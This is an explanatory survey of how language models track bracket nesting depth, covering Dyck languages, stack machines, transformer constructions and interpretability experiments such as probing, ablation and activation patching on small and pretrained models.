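# Bracket and nesting-depth tracking in pretrained language models

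## Brackets, stacks and the ways of looking inside a language model

Bracket tracking means keeping a record, while reading a text from left to right, of which opening brackets have not yet been closed. Every compiler does this with a few lines of code. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, has no such code. Whatever it does about brackets, it learned from examples and carries out using some of its hundred million to several billion trained parameters. Researchers have searched pretrained models for the parts responsible, to find out whether they form a mechanism small enough for a person to write down.

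An unfinished line of Python shows what such a machine would have to supply:

`print(len(set(names[0`

Four brackets are open here, three round and one square, so the line needs `]` and then `)))`. Getting this right requires both the number of open brackets and their order, since the square bracket opened last and must close first. A `)` straight after the `0` would be a syntax error, even though three round brackets are still open. Neither the number nor the order determines when to close, because the line could also continue as `names[0:5`. For this reason, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, put a comment such as `#print a string 12` above each of their test lines. Without the comment, another digit is as good a continuation as a bracket.

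### Depth, stacks and Dyck languages

Call an opening bracket an opener and a closing bracket a closer. The nesting depth at some point in a text is the number of openers not yet closed there. In a well-formed text that is a subtraction:

depth = openers so far − closers so far

The matching opener is the most recent opener not yet closed, and it fixes the type of the next closer.

Theorists study nesting using strings made only of brackets. Dyck(k, D) is the set of correctly nested strings with k bracket types, nested at most D deep. For example, `([]{()})` belongs to Dyck(3, 3), while `([)]` belongs to no Dyck language. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) starts from a theorem by Chomsky and Schützenberger that makes these languages important beyond brackets. By this theorem, every context-free language, the class that linguists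 and compiler writers use to describe nested structure, can be produced from some Dyck language by filtering it with a finite-state rule and relabelling the symbols. The depth bound reflects natural language, where clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

The standard way to check a bracket string uses a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. Each opening bracket goes on top (a push). Each closing bracket takes the top item off (a pop), and the string is wrong if the two types differ or the stack was already empty. Here is the procedure on `([]{()})`.

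| Position | Token | Action | Stack afterwards, top at the right | Depth | Closer allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | push | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | push | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | pop | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | push | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| 5 | `(` | push | `( { (` | 3 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | pop | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| 7 | `}` | pop | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | pop | empty | 0 | none |

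After position 6, the nearest opener is the round one at position 5, but it is already closed, and the next closer has to be `}`. A model that copied the type of the latest opener would get this wrong. After position 7, the matching opener is six places back, at position 1. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, name the depth, the type on top of the stack and the distance to the matching opener as variables with an exact value at every position. Few language model behaviours can be checked against exact values like these, which is a large part of why experimenters like the task.

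A counter is a machine whose only memory is a number that goes up at an opener and down at a closer. This is enough for one bracket type, since a string is correct if the number never drops below zero and ends at zero. A counter fails for two types because the number runs 1, 2, 1, 0 on both the incorrect `([)]` and the correct `([])`. Separate counters for each type also fail, since each type's count goes up once and down once in both strings. Handling two types requires a pushdown automaton, which has a finite set of rules and a stack where it pushes and pops opener types. Yao and colleagues point out that a single control state is enough for Dyck strings. The stack holds all of the automaton's memory, and each bracket type needs only two rules.

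Unlike Dyck strings, real code can contain brackets that don't affect nesting. In `print(")")`, the bracket between the quotation marks closes nothing, so a tracker for Python also has to detect whether each bracket is inside a string or a comment.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token rather than classifying finished strings as valid or invalid, so a definition of generating a language has to use those probabilities. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, count a model as generating a language if there is some threshold ε above zero such that the strings of the language are exactly those in which every token gets a probability of at least ε. For Dyck(k, D), this means that all k openers must reach the threshold wherever the depth is below D, exactly one closer must reach it wherever the depth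 is above zero, and the end of the string must reach it at depth zero.

### How many states a depth bound leaves

With no limit on depth the stack can grow for ever, and no finite list of states covers it. A bound of D makes the language finite-state, because a state is now one of a limited number of possible stacks. With one bracket type only the height of the stack matters, which gives D + 1 states. With k types there are k^j ways to fill a stack of height j, and adding up the heights from 0 to D gives

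1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

All of these states are necessary, because different stacks need different closers to finish the string and a machine that merged two of them would get one wrong. The count omits the one extra state for strings that have already broken a rule. Hewitt and colleagues give k^(D+1) − 1, which is exact for two bracket types and too high by a factor of k − 1 for more than two, but their argument depends only on the order of magnitude.

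The formulas give 17 states for Dyck(1, 16), 2,047 for Dyck(2, 10) and 5,726,623,061 for Dyck(4, 16). Listing the states of the last machine is impractical, but its rules consist of four pushes, four pops and a height limit, and 33 bits are enough to encode its current state. Encoding also greatly reduces the size of a network. For a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and a depth bound of three, Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a network with one hidden unit per state would need about 10^20 units, while their construction, which stores the stack slot by slot, needs 150.

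The next prediction depends on very little of the state, though. Dyck(4, 16) has only nine sets of legal next tokens: one at depth zero, four at the depths in between (one for each type on top of the stack), and four at depth 16, where no further opener may follow. Two of the 5.7 billion states can therefore allow the same next tokens for many steps, then differ when enough brackets have closed to expose the lower layers of the stack.

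### The parts of a transformer

The pretrained models in the bracket studies are all transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a vector. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, describe one layer as two additions:

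stream ← stream + outputs of the attention heads

stream ← stream + output of the MLP

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At the current token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position so far. The head turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions, after one more linear map. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the prefix could therefore in principle provide the depth, with openers contributing +1 and closers −1.

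The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. Each of its neurons scales a fixed output vector by a coefficient that depends on the input, so a neuron can only move the stream forwards or backwards along one line. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

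A component is a head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron. Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and public training checkpoints, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and MLPs. CodeLlama-7b, a larger model for code, has 1,024 heads and 131,072 MLP neurons. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so a researcher can attribute a share of the final logits to each one, apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding. A circuit is a set of components, together with the quantities they pass on, that accounts for one behaviour.

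A language model does not always process one push or pop per step, because its tokeniser can merge several brackets into one token. Miller and colleagues note that CodeLlama's tokeniser turns the last two brackets of `print(str(1))` into a single token, `))`. A counter or stack machine meant to describe such a model must therefore treat `))` as one input symbol with two pops. Rai and colleagues found the same merging in all seven models they studied. Runs of one, two, three and four closing parentheses each have their own token, and the tokenisers split longer runs into these. At the end of a nested call, the model therefore has to commit to a number of brackets at once by choosing among these tokens, although nothing in the architecture relates them to one another as one, two, three and four. In principle, a model could write `))` where three brackets are due and add the missing one afterwards,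 but Rai and colleagues report that a model that departs in this way from how its tokeniser would group the brackets hardly ever completes the line correctly.

### Probes, attention patterns, the logit lens, ablation and patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The bracket studies use methods from this field, and disagreements over their findings are often about what a method can show.

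A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a quantity, such as nesting depth, from a model's activations at a given layer. If it predicts the right values on text it was not fitted to, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. This does not show whether any later component uses the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on small transformers from which depth is easy to decode, yet removing the directions that the probe relies on has almost no effect on their behaviour. A probe may also score well by reading something that merely correlates with depth, such as a token's position in the line.

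Reading attention patterns is more direct. A head's attention weights show which positions it draws on at a given token. They do not show what information it takes from those positions, since by the middle layers the stream at a position holds much besides its own token, or whether the result matters. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck strings and got accuracies of 97% or more from models whose second-layer attention weights did not single out the matching opener. They also proved that one layer's attention pattern can be close to random while the network as a whole still works. An orderly pattern is therefore a good reason to form a hypothesis about a head, but the network may still have a method when the pattern is disorderly.

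The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final activation, to show which tokens that activation favours. Researchers can apply it to the whole residual stream after some layer or to what a single head adds. They often report a logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus that of a plausible wrong one (for example, `)))` minus `))`). The subtraction matters with brackets because a component that raises every closing token equally has not helped the model count brackets.

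The logit lens misses anything that the model does not express in terms of output tokens. If an early layer records the depth along a direction that only later layers translate into a preference for `))`, the lens will not show it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that intermediate states live in the same space as the output vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that how well this holds depends on the model. The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, but for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. To correct for this, they train a small adjustment for each layer and apply it before the projection. If the right closer first becomes the top token under the plain lens at a late layer, that is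 therefore weak evidence that the model had not worked out the depth earlier.

Ablation intervenes on a model to test whether a behaviour depends on a particular component, at least on the inputs tried. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and observes what breaks. If accuracy drops, the experimenter still can't tell which of the many things the component carries was important. A more precise version removes only part of the output. Ji and colleagues delete the directions that carry one variable and compare the damage with that from deleting an equal number of random directions.

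An ablation that causes no drop in performance is harder to interpret. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the head that normally does the task, and then make up for much of the loss.

Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as three runs: one on a source prompt, one on a slightly different target prompt, and one on the target prompt with a single activation copied in from the source run. If the third run's output moves towards the source's answer, the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

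Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. If two heads can each supply the nesting depth alone, restoring either one repairs the output, but spoiling only one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not repair it.

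Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, and it cannot separate the effects of things that change together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the second problem among patching's main risks, and it is common in bracket prompts. Going from `str(12` to `str(str(12` raises the depth by one, but it also lengthens the prompt and shifts the digits to later positions. The pair `()(` and `(((` avoids these changes because both prompts have the same length and last token, with depths of 1 and 3. But the number of opening brackets still rises with the depth, as it must when the length is fixed. A clean pair is easier to find for bracket type, since `([` and `({` differ only in which bracket has to close next.

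### State in a recurrent network and in a transformer

In a recurrent network, the older design for processing text, the notion of a state is unproblematic. The network carries one vector from token to token and updates it by a fixed function, which Hewitt and colleagues write in general form as

h_t = A(h_(t−1), w_t)

where w_t is the token at step t. All that the network retains of the prefix is in h_t. Whatever record of open brackets it has must be there too, and one can watch it change as each bracket arrives. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported individual cells that switched on inside quotation marks or inside the parentheses after an `if`, and others whose activation rose with the indentation of a block of code.

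A transformer keeps keys and values for every token so far, at every layer, instead of a single such vector, so its store grows with the text. When a closer is due, the model can search the prefix for the matching opener, and no single position has to hold the whole stack. Yao and colleagues compare the memory that the two architectures need for Dyck(k, D). A recurrent network of fixed precision needs an amount proportional to D log k, because its one vector must hold the entire stack, whereas a transformer can use an amount per token that grows only with log k. However, the transformer's numerical precision must rise with the logarithm of the text's length, and its computation grows with the square of that length.

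It is therefore not obvious what state a transformer is in after a given bracket. A researcher who wants to compare it with a counter or a stack machine has to choose some of its activations to treat as the state. Checking that the machine and the network agree on the next token is far too weak a test of this choice, because billions of different stacks share only nine sets of legal next tokens. A faithful transition is a state change in the extracted machine that matches the network's own state change on the same token. For example, when the machine goes from depth 2 to depth 3, the chosen activations change from those that encode 2 to those that encode 3. The match must also hold under intervention, so if an experimenter overwrites the activations with those for depth 5, the next opening bracket must change them to those for depth 6.

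## How small transformers trained only on brackets find the matching one

Transformers trained only on bracket strings are good controls, because a method that misreads a model trained on this single task is unlikely to do better on a pretrained model that also performs thousands of others. Yao and colleagues wrote by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck(k, D), which gives researchers an example of what a solution could look like before they examine a trained model.

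### Counting in one layer and looking up in the next

Each position starts with a code for its bracket type, its place in the input as a fraction (t/n), and a bit that is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. Two more slots start empty and will hold the depth. The start token before the string also has a bit of 1, so the network counts it as an opener that is never closed.

The first layer's counting head has the same query and the same key everywhere, so at position t it gives each of the t tokens so far a weight of 1/t. The values are +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, and the head's output is

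(openers so far − closers so far) / t = c/t

The count c includes the start token, which makes it one higher than the nesting depth.

The next layer needs c itself, because c/t takes different values for the same count at different positions. To get rid of t, the construction uses layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. From c/t and 1/t (which an extra head can supply), the MLP forms the pair

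((D + 2 − c)/t, c/t)

Both numbers contain the same factor 1/t, so rescaling the pair to length 1 removes it. The MLP also writes a negative copy of the pair, which keeps the mean at zero. The result is a point on a quarter circle, at an angle that depends only on the count:

code(c) = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(c/(D + 2 − c))

Representing counts as points on a circle also lets attention match equal counts. Attention scores a key by its dot product with the query, so if counts were plain numbers, a query of 3 would give a key of 4 a higher score than a key of 3. The dot product of two points on the unit circle is 1 if they coincide and less than 1 otherwise, so a key with the same count as the query gets the highest score.

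In the second layer, a matching head at position t gives every position j up to t the score

20D² × code(c_t)·code(c_j) + j/n + 2 × (1 if j is an opener, otherwise 0)

The first term gives higher scores to positions with the same count, the last to openers, and j/n to more recent positions. The factor 20D² is large enough that no position with the wrong count can get the highest score. The head then puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, which theorists call hard attention. In the soft attention of ordinary transformers, every position gets some weight.

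The head fetches the latest opener with the current count, which is always the matching one. An opener that raised the count to c stays open until the count falls to c − 1. If the count has since returned to c, a later opener must have raised it, and that opener is now on top of the stack. The second MLP reads the type of the fetched opener and allows the closer of that type. It also allows any opener if the depth is below D. If the head fetched the start token, the MLP allows the string to end instead of allowing a closer.

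Take the first six brackets of `([]{()})`, after which the next closer has to be `}`. With D = 3 and n = 10 (the start token, eight brackets and an end token), the formulas give these values:

| t | Token | Count c | Average c/t | Code | Score seen from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1.000 | (0.970, 0.243) | 135.3 |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 1.000 | (0.832, 0.555) | 168.4 |
| 3 | `[` | 3 | 1.000 | (0.555, 0.832) | 182.3 |
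| 4 | `]` | 2 | 0.500 | (0.832, 0.555) | 166.6 |
| 5 | `{` | 3 | 0.600 | (0.555, 0.832) | **182.5** |
| 6 | `(` | 4 | 0.667 | (0.243, 0.970) | 172.1 |
| 7 | `)` | 3 | 0.429 | (0.555, 0.832) | 180.7 |

The count is 3 at positions 3, 5 and 7, but the averages there are 1.000, 0.600 and 0.429. Normalisation removes this difference. The MLP forms the pair (0.4, 0.6) at position 5 and (0.286, 0.429) at position 7, and both become (0.555, 0.832) when rescaled to length 1. The head at position 7 then selects the `{` at position 5. The `(` at position 6 is more recent but has the wrong count, so it scores about ten points lower.

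The closed `[` at position 3 scores only 0.2 below `{`, and that margin comes entirely from the position term. Soft attention on the same scores would put about 50% of its weight on `{` and 41% on `[`, so the fetched type would be a blend of the two. A real transformer has to multiply its scores by a large factor to put nearly all the weight on `{`. This factor has to grow with the length of the input, because the position term separates neighbouring positions by only 1/n.

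Each position ends up storing only the number of unclosed brackets and the type of the most recent one. When a closing bracket leaves an older bracket as the most recent unclosed one, the network finds that older bracket again by its count.

### What happens as the strings get longer

Two prefixes of length t can only differ in depth by an even number, so the smallest gap in the average that the network has to detect is 2/t, which is 0.2 at position 10 and 0.002 at position 1,000. If the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, neighbouring depths eventually become identical, so the construction's precision has to grow with log n. Yao and colleagues prove that hard-attention networks cannot recognise bracket strings with a precision that grows more slowly, even if the strings are at most two deep.

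*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows that hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise balanced strings of unlimited depth, even with unlimited precision and only one bracket type. In any such network, one can fix a small share of the input tokens so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining tokens, however long the input is. If the first fifth of a string is all `(` and the last fifth is all `)`, the middle determines whether the string balances, but the output depends on almost none of the middle.

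A depth limit rules out long runs of openers, so the argument no longer applies. For this case, Yao and colleagues give a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that uses a different algorithm from the one above. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched token on each side and marks itself as matched if it forms a pair with one of them. On `([]{()})`, the first layer matches `[]` and the inner `()`, the second matches the curly brackets, the third matches the outer pair, and the fourth checks that no brackets are left unmatched. The network recognises nested brackets without computing depth, but it needs to attend to tokens on the right, which a language model predicting the next token cannot do.

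For soft attention, Hahn proves that changing one token before the last moves the final vector by an amount of order 1/n, where n is the string's length. In a string that begins with `(` and continues with hundreds of closed pairs, replacing the first bracket with `[` changes the required closer from `)` to `]` but barely moves the vector the model uses to predict it. As the string grows, the model's probabilities for the two cases converge. If the cases are equally likely and the model gives the same probabilities for both, its average cross-entropy (the usual training loss) on the closer is at least log 2, about 0.69. Limiting depth alone does not prevent this, because the string in this example is only two deep.

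For a string of n tokens, Hahn's proof bounds any single attention weight by exp(2A)/(n − 1), where A is the largest size an attention score can reach. If A is 10, the bound is above 1 for every string shorter than about 485 million tokens, so it rules out nothing at those lengths. Hahn calls his results asymptotic. He notes that some transformer can handle all strings up to any chosen length without mistakes, though the number of layers and heads or the size of the weights must grow with that length.

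The limit does not apply to the two-layer construction because the construction breaks Hahn's assumption that no step of the network can magnify small differences by more than a fixed factor. Layer normalisation magnifies the difference between c/t and (c + 1)/t by a factor that grows with t, which is how the construction recovers the count. Yao and colleagues use this to extend the construction to unlimited depth, but the network must then also receive the length n as an input.

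Small trained transformers do well on strings too short for these problems to arise. Yao and colleagues trained models on Dyck(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. When position was encoded as a plain fraction, models with two or more layers chose closing brackets almost perfectly in both length ranges. Two standard position encodings worked equally well up to 700 tokens but did not generalise to longer strings. A two-layer transformer needed 30 numbers per position to exceed 95% accuracy on the longer strings, while an LSTM, a common recurrent network, needed 50.

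### Trained models that look up the matching opener

We cannot tell from these scores whether a trained network uses the hand-written algorithm. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports probes and interventions on models small enough to check. They have two layers with one head each and learned Dyck(20, 10) from 10,000 strings. They got 98.2% to 100% of closers right when the closer was at least ten positions after its opener. Accuracy was above 99.8% on each of four harder variants, which had up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18.

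The attention in these models resembles the construction. The first layer spreads its attention widely, as a counting head would. At closing brackets, the second layer puts about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opener, compared with about 1.3% if it attended to everything equally. This pattern is already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

The probes take the final layer's output as input. A classifier recovers the bracket type on top of the stack without error, even on strings longer or deeper than those used to fit it. The depth probe is less accurate. Its predictions correlate with the true depth at 0.67 and explain 44% of the variance, though they explain 71% to 89% in the harder variants. The probe for distance, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree of nested brackets, performs poorly. Its predictions correlate with the true distance at 0.35,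 and its squared error is larger than that of always guessing the average.

When the experimenters then deleted the depth directions from the residual stream, the harder variants lost no accuracy. The table shows the effects of deleting distance directions in the base model and of preventing the second layer from attending to the matching opener in the harder variants.

| What they removed | Change in accuracy | Change for a random choice of the same size |
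|---|---|---|
| 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 distance directions (half of the space) | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| Attention to the matching opener | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Blocking one attention link per prediction removes almost all of the model's ability to match distant brackets, but deleting a few distance directions does less harm than deleting random directions.

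The models may still use depth to find the matching opener. The probes found their directions in the output of the final layer, and the second layer's attention has already retrieved the opener by then. In the hand-written network, too, deleting the depth code after this lookup is complete would not change the choice of closer, because the second MLP uses depth only to determine whether another opener may follow.

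An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this. The experimenters removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, where the head decides which position to attend to. The attention weight on the matching opener fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information, although keeping only the probes' directions was also harmful. The models most likely use something related to nesting to find the opener, and then need only its type.

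Patching helps locate the lookup. The experimenters changed the type of an opener so that the model predicted the wrong closer, then copied activations from the unchanged run into the position where the model makes that prediction. Copying activations from any point before the second layer's attention did not restore the correct prediction at all, so the opener's type had not yet reached that position. Copying them from after that attention step restored it fully. The experimenters acknowledge that this second result was guaranteed, because no later step brings in information from other positions.

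One training run from a different random starting point reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in the first layer instead. The layer also varied somewhat between runs when the experimenters trained the architecture on simple English sentences where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. In three of four runs, blocking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance, but in the fourth they had to block the link in both layers.

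The paper names two limits. All its models have two layers and one head, so larger models may behave differently. Both of its tasks depend on fetching a single token, which favours looking up one position over spreading computation across many. The contrast between what a probe can read and what the model needs might be weaker in a task that combines several hidden quantities.

### Accurate models without a visible lookup

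An earlier result shows how far a model can depart from this picture and still close brackets correctly. Wen and colleagues, whose accurate two-layer models often had disorderly attention maps, also worked out what the attention in such a model has to satisfy. Their theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let e(x) be the vector that it passes on for bracket x, and let W be the matrix that the second layer uses to compare keys with queries. A model that predicts optimally at every length must then satisfy

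(e(opener) − e(closer))ᵀ W (e(q₁) − e(q₂)) = 0

for every matching pair of opener and closer, and for any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂ from which the second layer may look back.

This balance condition requires only that the ratio of the attention weight on an opening bracket to the weight on its matching closing bracket be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. The ratio can take any value. With a constant ratio, the model can scale the information it takes from the two brackets so that their contributions cancel.

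The proof inserts many copies of a closed pair such as `()` into a string, which does not change the correct next closer. If the contributions of the two brackets in a pair do not cancel, the remainder grows with every copy until it dominates the second layer's output. Layer normalisation then keeps only the direction of that remainder, so the output no longer shows which opener is still unclosed. The model can therefore be correct at every length only if closed pairs add nothing to the output.

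Perfectly even attention satisfies the condition. To see how a model could solve the task with it, let every opener add a vector for its type and depth, and let its closer subtract the same vector. For `([]{()`, the second layer's sum is

`(` at depth 1 + `[` at 2 − `[` at 2 + `{` at 2 + `(` at 3 − `(` at 3 = `(` at depth 1 + `{` at depth 2

The sum encodes the stack, and a sufficiently powerful MLP can read the type of the deepest item from it. The proof uses a six-layer MLP, which is deeper than the MLPs in ordinary transformers. But models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be even also reached more than 99% accuracy.

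In this solution the last position holds every open bracket, whereas in the lookup construction of Yao and colleagues it holds only the top one. This difference matters for extracting a machine. The attention map is the same for every string of a given length, so it shows neither a stack nor a matching opener.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training avoids such solutions. They trained models with two layers and one head on Dyck(2, 4), using strings shorter than 28 tokens. For each architecture, they compared the second-layer attention maps of 40 runs with different random starting weights. On one test string, `[[[[]]]](((())))`, the average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without. Maps filled with random weights would differ by 2.85, so the maps of two equally accurate models were only a little more alike than chance. When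 they restricted the first layer's output to one particular encoding of bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24.

These models were highly accurate on short strings but did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, so their early accuracy did not mean that they had found a general method. The models that violated the balance condition most tended to do worst. Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for changing predictions when nested, closed brackets came before the string. This brought the attention closer to balance and improved accuracy on long strings. The condition is thus useful for understanding a model's behaviour, even though a picture of the attention weights doesn't show whether the model meets it.

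The models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* look much tidier, and it is unclear why. They had to distinguish at least 20 bracket types instead of two, and they trained on strings of up to 512 tokens. Both conditions might make a sharp lookup easier to learn than a sum that cancels exactly, but confirming this would require experiments that change one condition at a time. A pretrained model could have learned either solution. Both solutions get the depth by averaging over the prefix, and this averaging also appears in a model trained on Python.

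### Attention patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

An attention pattern may reveal which rule a model has learned even if the pattern doesn't help the computation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as correct or incorrect. They chose training strings that fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule requires a string to have as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero. The training data contained no strings like `)(`, which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

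All the models classified strings like those in training with at least 99% accuracy. On 1,000 strings with equal numbers of openers and closers but incorrect nesting, some models correctly rejected nearly all of them, and others accepted nearly all. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Some of these, all trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), judged the new strings by their first bracket, though they did not do this on strings like those in training. Models with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or a rule that only compares the number of openers and closers, depending on the training settings and on chance.

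Li and colleagues wanted to predict a model's choice from its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, give positions of negative depth either more or less weight than the other positions. They counted a head as tracking depth if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately. The attention patterns still improved the prediction when the training settings were known.

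The experimenters then replaced all attention with even attention, the setting that Wen and colleagues had proved sufficient for generating bracket strings. On familiar strings, accuracy dropped by only half a percentage point on average. On the new strings, the effect depended on the type of head:

- Some heads always favoured positions of negative depth. Models with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect if the heads help to detect violations.
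- Other heads favoured negative or non-negative positions according to the depth at the end of the string. Models with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings.

Heads of the second type were far more common. Their presence correlated with following the nesting rule across models, but removing them made the models follow the rule more consistently. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

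The intervention cannot show what any single head does, because it flattens every head at once. A head that seems harmful may only occur alongside one that is. The results still weaken a common inference from ablation. Someone who tested these models only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter, and would have missed large effects on new strings. The effect sizes on familiar and new strings correlated only weakly, at 0.24.

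A head's role can also change with the input. A quarter of the heads that adapted to the final depth on familiar strings always favoured negative positions on the new strings. A bracket head in a pretrained model could be checked in the same way, by repeating the test on code with unusual nesting. A description fitted to ordinary code may fail there even if the model's answers stay correct.

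## Nesting depth read from the activations of models processing real code

In real code, most tokens leave the nesting depth unchanged and deep nesting is rare, so a probe can score well by guessing a shallow depth everywhere. High accuracy is therefore easier to get, and harder to interpret, than on strings made only of brackets, where every token changes the depth. A code model has to track nested blocks as well as brackets. Blocks are the bodies of functions, loops and conditionals, which Python marks by indentation and languages such as Java mark with curly brackets.

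### Bracket depth in Python functions

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested bracket depth on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, cut into 256-token chunks. A script kept a count as it scanned the characters, adding one at every `(`, `[` or `{` and subtracting one at every `)`, `]` or `}`. Each token's label is the count after its last non-whitespace character, so a token such as `))` gets the depth after both brackets have closed.

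The script does not recognise strings or comments. In `print(")")`, it treats the quoted bracket as a closer, and its count falls to 0 while the call is still open. Jiang therefore calls the label a bracket count rather than a nesting depth.

The experiment used two pretrained models of similar size, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers. Mamba-130M is a 24-layer non-transformer model that updates a running state from token to token, as a recurrent network does. Jiang replaced each model's output layer with one that predicts the depth label, then trained the whole model further on this task until it got 90% of the labels right. Jiang did four such runs per model, and in each run used a separate linear classifier at every layer to test whether the label could be read from the residual stream.

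This extra training taught the models to report depth, so a successful probe does not show whether a code model tracks depth when its only task is to predict the next token.

At what Jiang calls the input layer, the probes already read the depth correctly for 85.9% of tokens in Pythia and 81.6% in Mamba. Their accuracy came within one percentage point of its maximum for each model 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's. In models that Jiang trained on bracket strings, depth also became readable early in Pythia but only gradually in Mamba.

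Jiang attributes the high starting values to the labels, most of which are shallow, but the 85.9% could also come partly or wholly from a real depth count. The input layer seems to be the output of the first block rather than the raw token vectors, because 55% and 83% match layers 6 of 11 and 19 of 23 if layers are numbered from 0 after the first block. If so, one attention layer has already run in Pythia, and a single layer of averaging can supply most of what a depth count needs. Jiang's own four-layer transformers computed depth this way on bracket strings. All four first-layer heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with some preference for recent tokens, and the MLP extracted the depth from the result.

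### What a skewed label hides

Only 7 of the 16 possible label values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and a larger sample did not contain the others. As an invented example of how this affects accuracy, suppose that of 1,000 tokens, 700 have depth 0, 220 have depth 1, 70 have depth 2 and 10 have depth 3.

| Probe | Accuracy over all tokens | Average of the accuracies at each depth |
|---|---|---|
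| Always answers 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Tells 0 from 1, and answers 1 for anything deeper | 92% | 50% |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows balanced accuracy. The probe in the second row never identifies a nested bracket, so its 92% overall accuracy is misleading. Jiang found that overall and balanced accuracy differ by as much as 55 points on the Python data, and the 85.9% and 81.6% figures are overall accuracies.

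Jiang concludes that the skew rules out any claim about how well these models represent depth in absolute terms. It also rules out any claim about deep nesting, because the data contain almost no deep labels. Comparing layers is safer because every layer is probed with the same labels, but in the invented example, a probe could come within one point of its best accuracy before it classified a single depth-3 token correctly. The 55% mark may therefore show only where the probe can distinguish the shallowest depths.

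A useful evaluation reports accuracy separately at each depth, next to that of some simple predictors. The simplest always predicts the most common depth. A better one predicts the most common depth for the current token, which is informative in code because commas often appear inside brackets and `def` almost never does. Another uses only the token's position. On bracket strings, Jiang found that position alone gives 24% accuracy, compared with 9% for a random choice among the 11 depths. When Jiang shuffled whole label sequences between strings and trained new probes on them, accuracy stayed at 24%, so the real probes' scores of up to 100% did not come from the classifier's capacity. Jiang reports these checks only for artificial tasks.

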